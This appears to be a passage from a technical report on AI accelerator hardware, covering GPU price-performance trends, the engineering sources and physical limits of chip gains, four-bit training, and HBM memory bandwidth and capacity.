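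Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also found a faster trend, a doubling every 2.07 years, among the 26 GPUs in their data that researchers had used for machine learning. They suspected that laboratories had started to buy better GPUs, and preferred the slower rate as a measure of progress in the underlying technology. The same concern applies to any series weighted by spending, such as Epoch AI's 49%, which measures what buyers got for their money. Part of that gain may come from buyers making better choices.

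Prices are the weakest part of the data. NVIDIA rarely announces official prices for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own, so a launch price is usually an estimate. Both studies compare a Blackwell Ultra chip with the H20, which NVIDIA slowed down to comply with US export controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the Blackwell Ultra chip delivers 5.2 times as much total processing performance per dollar, while Epoch AI's figures give 7.3 times. The specifications of both chips are public, so nearly all of this gap must come from the price estimates.

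The measured trend also depends on what the price includes. For its trend in leading chips, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU NVIDIA server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the networking and other hardware. The spending-weighted series counts only the accelerators. If the rest of the server improves more slowly per dollar than the chip, a chip-only price overstates the progress for a customer buying the whole server.

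Inflation makes less difference, about four percentage points a year in the recent series. No price index is the obvious one to use. Epoch AI adjusted server prices with a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses US consumer prices, because these reflect what else the money could have bought. That chart also measures every chip's performance in 32-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out much of the gain from the shorter number formats developers now use for training.

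Some disagreements between estimates are only apparent. Baily and colleagues, whose work Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss, found that the cost of GPU computing falls by about 24% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 32% more computing each year, which is closer to the estimates in the table than the 24% figure suggests.

### The newest chips

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, the successor to Blackwell, shows how much room there is for choice. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that large cloud companies will pay $55,000 per GPU and $7.8 million for a rack of 72, against about $4 million for a rack of GB300s. The price of the GPUs alone rises by 57%, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Combining these prices with the peak speeds of the two chips gives the following:

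| Number format | B300 (PFLOP/s) | Rubin (PFLOP/s) | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar of GPU price | Gain per dollar of rack price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.25 | 4 | 1.8× | 1.1× | 0.9× |
| FP8 | 4.5 | 17.5 | 3.9× | 2.5× | 2.0× |
| FP4 | 14 | 35 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |

A Rubin rack would give slightly less peak speed per dollar than the rack it replaces for training in BF16, but twice as much for training in FP8. At a price of $55,000, Rubin would score about 4.2 on the bit-adjusted scale in the chip table above, 1.8 times the GB300's score.

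Peak speed may understate the Rubin chip's performance per dollar. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report early tests in which engineering samples of the Rubin rack ran the language model DeepSeek R1 with five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack. The bit-adjusted peak speeds, which leave out memory bandwidth among other things, would suggest 2.4 times. However, this result covers one model on one kind of work, and similar tests can also favor older hardware. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, one million tokens cost $0.70 on the GB200 and $0.83 on the newer GB300 when both produced 141 tokens per second for each user, though the ranking can differ at other speeds.

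In the chip table, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 provide far more computing power per dollar than any NVIDIA chip, but those figures are based on what Google and Amazon pay to have the chips made. Nobody else could buy them at that price. Google's newer TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. An outside customer who paid more than about 2.3 times the price of an H100 for one would therefore get fewer 8-bit operations per dollar than with the H100.

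Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X has a 16-bit peak 12% above the B300's. It therefore offers more 16-bit speed per dollar unless it costs over 12% more. Epoch AI has a price estimate for the MI355X but plots AMD's chips in a group with Huawei's and several of Google's TPUs. That group scored 2.42 at the end of 2025, slightly better than the GB300, possibly because of the TPUs' low prices.

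### Margins, scarcity and rents

The TPU v6e offers 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as the GB200, but this comparison is largely between Google's cost and NVIDIA's selling price. Selling the GB200 at 3.3 times its cost, a gross margin of 70%, would produce the same gap even if the two chips performed equally well and cost the same to make. Some of the gap is probably due to design, but the published prices are not enough to determine how much.

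A change in margins can therefore look like a change in technology. A company that cuts its margin from 75% to 50% halves its price and doubles its price-performance. A change in accounting can have a similar effect. Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, and once these sales enter Epoch AI's data, Epoch AI intends to switch to the average price that all customers pay. The measured price-performance of TPUs will then probably drop, even though the chips will be the same.

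Export rules have also lowered the average performance per dollar. The think tank IFP describes the H20 as a downgraded version of NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. The H20 offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025, and without those purchases, the average for that quarter would have been about 9% higher.

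Scarcity shows up sooner in rental prices. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that tracks GPU prices, separates rental rates from the prices of chips and whole racks, and in 2026 the difference is large. In July, owning a B200 cost a hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centres) $1.73 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. In late November, the same chip rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two figures come from different sources and months, and a smaller company would have higher costs than a hyperscaler. Still, the rental price is 5.5 times the hyperscaler's cost, which leaves plenty of room for profit.

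Rents for older chips have also been high. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At $2.74, a dollar pays for 1.3 quintillion 16-bit operations at peak speed, compared with 0.85 quintillion on a B200 at $9.52 an hour. A renter may therefore get a third less peak arithmetic per dollar from the newer chip, although a buyer gets about three-quarters more. The H100 gives renters more peak arithmetic per dollar even at its advertised rate. Renters presumably pay extra for the B200's larger and faster memory, and because the chip is hard to get.

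Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius announced it would raise its hourly rates for four NVIDIA GPUs by 17% to 21% from 1 October. A 21% increase cuts performance per dollar by 17%, which cancels about six months of progress at 49% a year for a customer paying the new rate. Rents can also change quickly. In the last week of November, the B200's price rose and the B300's fell, shrinking the B300's premium over the B200 from about 27% to 14%.

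Shortages further up the supply chain also raise purchase prices. Morgan Stanley estimates that the memory in a Rubin rack costs over $2 million, up from $374,000 in the previous generation. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that the investment firm Bernstein expects memory prices to rise further in 2027 and NVIDIA to pass the cost on to customers. At $9.1 million per rack, the gain in FP4 performance per dollar of rack price would shrink from 1.3 times to 1.1 times.

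### Jumps and plateaus

The spending-weighted average looks like an S-curve. It stays near 0.9 through 2023, climbs steeply from late 2024, and flattens again at the end of 2025, when it rises by less than 3% in a quarter. A logistic curve fitted to the climb would level off at about 2.4.

That ceiling is roughly the price-performance of the GB300. Price-performance is nearly constant within the Hopper and Blackwell generations, so the average moves from Hopper's value to Blackwell's as buyers switch, then levels off once most of them have switched. The curve would look the same if chip design improved at a perfectly steady rate and NVIDIA released a new generation every two years. If Rubin sells at $55,000 and takes over the market as Blackwell did, the average will rise well above 2.4.

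Comparing hardware generations might be more informative than following the curve within one. At the prices of the time, the H100 offered about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar as the A100, the GB200 1.9 times as much as the H100, and the GB300 1.3 times as much as the GB200. Rubin would offer 1.8 times as much as the GB300. The gains do not shrink over time, as they would if a ceiling were close. But there are only four of them, and the prices are so uncertain that a measured gain of 1.3 times could actually be 1.6 times or no gain at all.

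The longer record covers more generations, and an exponential fits it well, accounting for about 90% of the variation in the logarithm of 16-bit price-performance since 2007, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. But the 17% gap between an exponential and a half-finished S-curve in the earlier example would still be hard to see here, because two careful estimates of a single chip's cost can easily differ by more than that. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt on engineering grounds that the trend will continue at its past rate, since they think shorter number formats and larger chips may soon bring diminishing returns.

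## Where chip gains come from and which sources can run out

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt the trend because of where the past gains came from. A chip's peak speed is the product of the number of arithmetic units, the work each does per cycle and the clock speed. Engineers have raised each of these factors in several ways, at different times and by very different amounts.

### NVIDIA's thousandfold decade

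The best-known breakdown of chip gains comes from Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) compared the 2012 K20X, which performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the 2022 H100, which performed 4,000 trillion, and split the gain into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion. Dividing the factors in the second breakdown by those in the first shows what changed between the H100 and the B200.

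| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | H100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 2× |
| Complex instructions, mainly tensor cores | 12.5× | none |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Structured sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× | none |
| Larger total die area | not counted | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4.8× |

Tensor cores and sparsity together gave a 25-fold gain in the first period and no further gain in the second. NVIDIA made up part of the difference by putting two chips in one package. The B200 also draws about four times as much power as the K20X, based on Dally's figures of a 5,000-fold gain in speed and a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency.

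Huang's law describes this progress. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* credits the name to IEEE Spectrum. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes Christopher Mims's 2020 version from the Wall Street Journal, in which the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years, or grows by at least 41% a year. NVIDIA's thousandfold version implies growth of 138% a year.

That version mixes number formats and, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, covers only five GPUs. Their own highest estimate, for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity, is 73% a year. They also consider the 138% useless for forecasting because number formats cannot keep getting shorter. Dally's figures support them, since without shorter formats and sparsity, the thousandfold gain shrinks to 31-fold in ten years, or 41% a year.

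Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing probably understates how much the other gains depend on manufacturing. The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and runs at 0.73 GHz, while the H100 has 80 billion and runs at 1.83 GHz. More transistors and a faster clock account for a factor of 28. The remaining factor of 36 comes from doing more arithmetic per transistor per cycle. Both ways of splitting the gain are legitimate. Short numbers and tensor cores let designers fit more multipliers into a given number of transistors, but a chip with a thousand times the arithmetic of a K20X still needs far more transistors.

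### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage to 70% of their original values, it takes up half the area, switches about 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power. The same chip can then hold twice as many transistors, all running faster, without getting hotter.

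This stopped working in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. Transistors in CMOS, the standard technology in nearly all processors, leak a little current even when they are off. At room temperature, each 60 millivolts that designers take off the switching threshold can multiply this leakage by as much as ten. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to roughly 10% at a tenth of that size. A later transistor design, the FinFET, cut leakage by orders of magnitude, but supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts.

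Now that voltage has stopped falling, a faster clock produces more heat. The arithmetic units in NVIDIA's first data-centre GPU, the C870 of 2007, ran at 1.35 GHz, and the H100's clock was only about a third faster 15 years later. (The K20X was unusually slow because NVIDIA had just traded clock speed for more units.) Energy efficiency has also improved more slowly, with operations per joule doubling every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards, according to the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite.

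Transistors have kept shrinking, though by less than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. In a "3-nanometre" process, the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 48 nanometres apart. In the 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use, the projected distance for 2037 is still 38 nanometres. If all other dimensions shrank in proportion, 1.6 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. Doubling every two years for 15 years would require 180 times as many, and nearly all of the difference would have to come from stacking transistors on top of each other.

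### Tensor cores and sparsity

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that this overhead uses 30 picojoules on an older manufacturing process, while a 16-bit multiply-add itself uses 1.5, so about 95% of the energy goes to overhead. A tensor core spreads the same overhead over many multiply-adds. NVIDIA's first version, in 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices in a single operation, combining 64 multiply-adds. In Dally's chart, peak speed rose from 21 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 125 trillion on the V100 a year later.

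The gains from this source have a calculable limit. Removing the overhead completely would cut the energy of the original instruction from 31.5 picojoules to 1.5, a factor of 21. A tensor-core instruction for 16-bit numbers already uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead, and the 8-bit version uses 160 for arithmetic. Removing the remaining overhead would make them only 1.27 and 1.19 times as efficient as they are now. The gains from tensor cores are close to a textbook S-curve, and most of the rise took place within a few years.

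Structured sparsity arrived in 2020 with the A100. If at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the hardware skips the zeros and finishes in half the time. To get this gain, developers must force a network into the pattern, which can reduce accuracy. Dally lists patterns with more zeros among the possible next steps. Skipping zeros wherever they fall would save more arithmetic, but Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, point out that it leads to irregular memory access, which general-purpose chips handle poorly.

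### Shorter numbers

A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit one takes 3.1, about 16 times as much for four times the bits. Addition and data movement grow only in proportion to the number of bits, so a whole chip gains less from lower precision than its multipliers do. NVIDIA introduced hardware for FP16 in 2016, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024. FP8 doubled the speed of FP16, and on the B200 FP4 doubled it again.

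Dally credits the three halvings of precision from 32 bits to four with a 32-fold speedup, or about 3.2 times per halving. Only two more halvings are possible, to two bits and then to one. Together they would make chips another ten times faster at the past rate, or four times faster if each one doubled the speed.

Even going from FP4 to a one-bit format may save less than a factor of four. NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of FP4, stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 values, so each value takes up 4.5 bits. A one-bit format with the same scale factors would need 1.5 bits, a third as much. Networks also lose capacity when their weights are stored in fewer bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) models this by treating a network with N weights as if it had only N·f(P), where P is the average number of bits per weight and f approaches 1 as P grows. Where f is one half, a developer would need twice as many weights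 to compensate, which would cancel the saving from halving the bits per weight.

### Can networks learn in four bits?

FP4 is a real gain for training only if networks still learn well with it. An FP4 number can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, so every other value has to be rounded. A training run repeats this rounding over trillions of tokens, so a small systematic error can build up.

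The longest controlled comparison is in NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and trained the same architecture in FP8. The training recipe has four parts:

- About 15% of the large layers, mostly the last ones, stay in a higher precision.
- A random rotation spreads unusually large values across their neighbours before rounding. It applies to both inputs of a multiplication, so it cancels out in the result.
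- The weights share scale factors in square blocks, which gives them the same rounded values in both directions of the training calculation.
- Gradients, the numbers that tell the program how to adjust the weights, are rounded at random. A value of 1.3 becomes 1.5 with 60% probability and 1 with 40%, so it is right on average.

The FP4 model's error on held-out text was less than 1% above the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% above it at the end. The two models did about equally well on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The FP4 model was about three points worse at coding, which NVIDIA suspects may be noise. Switching to 16-bit numbers for the last phase of training narrowed the gap in error.

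In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) improved this recipe and compared it with BF16. After a trillion tokens, the error was less than 1.2% higher than with BF16 for a model with 8 billion weights and less than 0.81% higher for one with 30 billion. When they put every large layer of the smaller model into FP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first, so encouraging results from short runs are weak evidence.

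The layers that stay in higher precision limit the speedup. NVIDIA kept 16% of the 12-billion-weight model's linear layers in BF16. If FP4 runs four times as fast as BF16, as on the GB200, and each linear layer needs equal work, the linear layers together take 0.16 + 0.84/4 = 0.37 of the original time, so they run 2.7 times as fast. On the GB300, where FP4 is six times as fast, the speedup is 3.3. However fast the low-precision format is, the speedup cannot exceed 6.25 unless developers also speed up the layers kept in BF16.

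NVIDIA now uses the four-bit format NVFP4 to train large models that it releases. It pretrained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which has 120 billion weights, on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and also used an NVFP4 recipe for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion weights. So four-bit training is stable at that scale, though measuring how much it reduces quality would require an equally large run in a format with more bits.

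Theory has not settled whether the penalty grows with scale. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) finds that recent methods have substantially narrowed the gap between FP4 and BF16, but its predictions include a persistent error. In a simplified mathematical model of training, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) shows that low precision need not set a minimum error. However, where rounding happens in the calculation can change how fast the error falls as computing budgets grow. If the error falls more slowly in FP4, the penalty will be larger for the biggest models than tests on small models suggest.

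### Bigger chips and more power

The machines that print circuits onto silicon expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, an area of 858 square millimetres known as the reticle limit. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so NVIDIA had almost no room left to enlarge it. The B200 of 2024 joins two dies of nearly the maximum size with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, and software treats them as one GPU. NVIDIA had put two dies on a board before, for example in the K80, but the connection between them was much slower.

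Moving from one compute die to two accounts for most of the recent gain in 16-bit speed. The B300's peak BF16 speed is 2.3 times the H100's, but it has twice as many dies, so the speed per die rose by only 14% in three years. Rubin also has two compute dies, and its speed per die is roughly twice the H100's after four years, a gain of only about 19% a year.

A second die doubles the speed of a GPU but also roughly doubles the silicon the buyer pays for. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* notes that larger chips in general may also raise performance without raising price-performance. Smaller dies can save some money because a smaller share of them contain a defect, but NVIDIA already limits the damage from defects by building spare units. The full H100 design has 18,432 basic arithmetic units, but the products on sale use at most 16,896.

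Higher power has a similar drawback. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the power rating of NVIDIA's fastest GPUs rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, or 8.6% a year. Without that increase, the GPUs' 16-bit speed would have grown by 55% a year instead of 69%. Ordinary expansion cards can draw only about 300 watts, so the fastest GPUs need special power supplies, and their owners must pay for the electricity and cooling.

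### How far the physics allows

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could ever become. Their model adds up the two largest energy costs of an operation:

energy per operation = (energy per transistor switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Heat limits how little energy a transistor can use, because one whose two states differ by too little energy will flip at random. Reliable storage probably takes ten to a hundred times the theoretical minimum energy. Wires may be the harder problem, because their capacitance per metre has not improved noticeably since at least 2007. Energy use scales with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would save about half the energy. Estimates of the lowest practical voltage range from about 0.2 to 0.5 volts.

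Ho and colleagues drew values for each quantity from a plausible range and repeated the calculation many times. The central estimate was 4,700 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to about 290 trillion 16-bit operations if energy grows with the square of the number of bits. The H100 performs 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 200-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so 40-fold and 1,000-fold are both quite possible.

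The B300 has used little of that room. At 1,100 watts it performs about 2 trillion BF16 operations per joule, 45% more than the H100 but still about 140-fold below the central estimate. The remaining gains would run out in the mid-2040s if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, or around 2036 if it doubles every 1.57 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed per watt in the fastest GPUs.

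The limit matters for prices because electricity does not get cheaper the way chips do. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Even if the chip were free, computing with it would be only 11 times cheaper. Any further reduction would need to come from better energy efficiency or cheaper power.

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried to estimate the maximum speed GPUs can reach. Using data on 1,948 GPUs, they found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all progress in 32-bit speed outside tensor cores. They extended both trends until transistors reached a minimum size, which could be as small as about 0.7 nanometres, and each core had the fewest transistors it needs to work. In their model, progress stops between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s.

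Chips have since easily passed this range, but only in lower-precision arithmetic. Rubin's peak is four times the top of the range in BF16 and 35 times in FP4. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 reaches about 67 trillion operations per second and each GPU in a GB200 about 80 trillion, both below the bottom of the range. The forecast may well prove right about the quantity it covers, but NVIDIA had already started using its transistors for lower-precision arithmetic. A limit on one source of progress is a poor predictor of total progress when designers can switch to another source. The model also leaves out three-dimensional chips.

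Other estimates allow for more improvement. Veedrac (2021), cited by Epoch AI, expects transistor density to rise another 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works. Cotra (2020), who also counts gains from specialised hardware and economic efficiency, projects that the price of computing will improve about a millionfold from its 2020 level before levelling off.

### The price of staying on schedule

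Sustaining Moore's law has taken a growing research effort. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept growing by about 35% a year, so growth per researcher fell by about 7% a year.

A simple version of their model shows what would happen if the number of researchers stopped rising. Let A be the density of chips and S the research effort:

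growth rate of A = c · S · A^(−β)

The exponent β measures how much harder each further gain becomes, and the historical rates give β = 0.07/0.35 = 0.2. If research effort S stayed constant, density would keep rising, but its growth rate would halve in about 15 years and continue to fall. In the long run, density would grow as the fifth power of time rather than exponentially. In this model, the straight line on the chart depends on exponential growth in research.

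Factories have become more expensive too. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles every four years, according to an old rule of thumb. In March 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC said its plans in Arizona would cost $165 billion and include six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors. Higher sales can pay for more expensive factories, but only if the market keeps growing.

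Companies accept these costs partly because Moore's law became a target. Memory makers planned their products around it, and those that fell behind schedule lost business to competitors. Around 1980, American companies developing 64-kilobit memory chips tried to include techniques meant for the following generation and ran into delays. Japanese companies upgraded an older design and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory. Later, equipment makers and chip companies used shared industry roadmaps to learn what the others would need and when.

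A shared target makes progress more regular, since companies spend whatever it takes to stay on schedule. It also makes the record harder to interpret. If rising spending keeps density growing at a steady rate, a chart of density will show no slowdown until companies decide the next generation is not worth the money.

### Candidates for the next gains

Stacked transistors are the most direct way to keep raising density. Every CMOS circuit needs two types of transistor, which today sit side by side. Placing one on top of the other could nearly halve the area. By the end of 2024, TSMC, Samsung and Intel had built experimental stacked devices, and the Belgian research centre imec expected production in the early 2030s. Stacking the pair gives a one-time gain of at most a factor of two, so further progress would need more layers.

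Three-dimensional packaging, which stacks finished dies, is already on the market. AMD's MI300X, released in 2023, has compute dies stacked on dies that hold cache memory and connections. Stacking shortens wires, which saves some of the energy that Ho and colleagues worry about. But heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones, and each layer adds the cost of more silicon.

Optical links carry data between chips as light. Sending one bit off a chip electrically uses 1 to 10 picojoules, according to Ho and colleagues, while a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules. NVIDIA announced network switches with built-in optics in March 2025. Optical links don't increase the amount of arithmetic a chip can do, but they can help many chips work as one, and they fall outside the assumptions behind the CMOS limit. Patel and Singh judge that photonic computing, which does the arithmetic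 itself with light, is not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models.

Better circuits may arrive sooner. Dally describes an NVIDIA test chip that performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt with 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, compared with 9 trillion for the H100 with 8-bit numbers. The test chip ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, where the clock is presumably close to its minimum of 152 MHz. A GPU built from this circuit would need about 12 times as much silicon at that speed as at the circuit's maximum of 1,760 MHz to do the same work per second. In 2024 Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware another ten times as efficient. That gain would sustain the average pace of the previous 12 years for about four more years.

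## Memory bandwidth and capacity

The memory capacity and bandwidth of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have grown at less than half the yearly rate of their 16-bit arithmetic speed. Engineers call the resulting limit on performance the memory wall. Capacity lags because memory cells are hard to shrink, and bandwidth lags because there is little room for wires between the memory and the processor.

### Why a memory cell is hard to shrink

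Accelerators keep model weights in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each DRAM cell consists of a transistor and a capacitor, which holds electric charge. A charged capacitor represents a 1 and an empty one a 0. When the chip reads a cell, the transistor connects the capacitor to a wire that many cells share, and an amplifier at the end of the wire detects whether the voltage rises or falls. Reading disturbs the charge, so the chip has to write the value back. The charge also leaks, so the chip has to refresh every cell many times a second.

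The wire starts at half the supply voltage V, and the cell shifts it by

ΔV = (V/2) · C_cell / (C_cell + C_wire)

where each C is a capacitance, the charge held per volt. With a supply of 1 volt, a cell of 10 femtofarads and a wire of 40, the shift is 0.1 volts. Halving the cell's capacitance reduces it to 0.056 volts, and the amplifier becomes more likely to mistake noise for data. A transistor in a processor only has to switch, so engineers can shrink it without preserving a stored charge. A DRAM capacitor has to hold nearly the same charge in less space.

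The capacitance of a DRAM cell's capacitor is proportional to the area of its plates divided by the thickness of the insulator between them. The insulator is already just a few nanometres thick, and a thinner one would leak more. Manufacturers therefore preserve the plate area by building the capacitor as a tall, narrow column. If the column's footprint halves, its width drops to 71% of what it was and its height has to rise to 141%, which doubles the ratio of height to width. The next halving doubles the ratio again, and the columns become harder to etch and keep upright.

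Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that 8-gigabit DRAM dies first appeared in 2014 and that a fourfold increase in density will take more than ten years. Earlier fourfold increases took three to six years, so annual growth has slowed from between 26% and 59% to less than 15%.

### Wires at the edge of the chip

On a flat chip, the connections to memory sit along the edge, while the arithmetic units fill the area inside. When engineers fit twice as many arithmetic units on the same die, the edge stays the same length. NVIDIA's dies are also close to the reticle limit, so their edges cannot get much longer. Bandwidth can still grow if each millimetre of edge carries more wires or each wire carries faster signals, but moving data over long wires uses a lot of energy. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from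 a separate DRAM chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules in an older, 45-nanometre process, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation.

HBM connects memory to the processor with shorter wires, and far more of them. An ordinary memory module exchanges data with the processor over 64 wires that cross a circuit board. An HBM stack is a pile of up to 16 DRAM dies with vertical wires running through them. The stack and the processor usually sit on a shared piece of silicon, whose wiring is fine enough for 1,024 or 2,048 data connections. Each stack is divided into channels that work independently. The early HBM standard from JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, allowed up to eight channels per stack, and HBM4 has 32, according to James (2025).

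Short wires also save energy. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, an HBM4 stack delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second on 40 watts, and an ordinary DDR5 module delivers 51 on 12 watts. That is about 3 picojoules per bit for HBM4 and 29 for DDR5. HBM doesn't improve the memory cell, though, because its dies use the same kind of capacitor as DDR5.

### Six generations of HBM

Ma and Patterson list the maximum figures for each generation:

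| Generation | Year | Data pins | Gigabits/s per pin | Stack bandwidth (GB/s) | Dies per stack | GB per die | Stack capacity (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
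| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 4 | 64 |

Stack bandwidth rose 16-fold in 13 years, or 24% a year. Faster pins account for a factor of eight and the wider interface for a factor of two. Capacity also rose 16-fold, with taller stacks and denser dies each contributing a factor of four. Taller stacks add no bandwidth, because all the dies share the same pins.

Until 2023, all the growth in stack bandwidth came from pin speed. HBM4 then doubled the number of pins and lowered the standard speed of each one. This change resembles a new S-curve taking over from an old one, although the table doesn't show how many more times manufacturers can double the number of pins. GPU designers have also increased bandwidth by adding stacks, from four on the V100 in 2017 to eight on Rubin.

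The chips now on sale include some with memory faster than JEDEC's standard and some with slower memory. NVIDIA first promised 22 terabytes per second for each Rubin GPU and cut the figure to 19.2 in September, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). With eight memory stacks per GPU, 19.2 terabytes per second requires 9.4 gigabits per second from each pin, 17% more than the 8 gigabits in the standard. The original 22 terabytes per second would have required 10.7 gigabits. Samsung has demonstrated 13 gigabits per second per pin, according to Siemens (2026).

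NVIDIA reduced the bandwidth of its eight-GPU Rubin server even more, from 176 to 130 terabytes per second, as HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) reports. The lower figure is almost exactly the standard speed. Rubin's memory capacity of 288 gigabytes comes to 36 per stack, well short of the 64 the standard allows, and is only 7% more than the 270 that Del Sozzo and colleagues list for the B300.

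### The measured gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted the same exponential model to memory as to arithmetic. The per-dollar columns divide by the GPU's launch price.

| Yearly growth, 2007–2025 | Fastest GPU of each year | Per dollar | All data-centre GPUs | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 69% | 38% | 62% | 41% |
| Memory capacity | 29.8% | 5.8% | 23.4% | 9.0% |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 5.6% | 22.6% | 7.8% |

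Bandwidth per dollar grows 5.6% a year, doubling every 13 years. Over the 18 years of the record, that trend gives a 2.7-fold increase, while 16-bit speed per dollar grew more than 300-fold.

NVIDIA adopted HBM in 2016 with the P100, which delivered 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice the best of the previous generation, though it held only half as much data. Since then, the bandwidth of GPUs with HBM has grown by 26.8% a year, about 14 percentage points faster than that of GPUs with the older GDDR memory. Most of this advantage disappears when bandwidth is measured per dollar, because GPUs with HBM cost more.

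These prices are for whole GPUs, so they include the processor and NVIDIA's margin. At the prices given earlier, bandwidth per dollar fell by about a quarter from the P100 to the H100, then tripled from the H100 to Rubin. Capacity per dollar is about a third lower on Rubin than on the B300.

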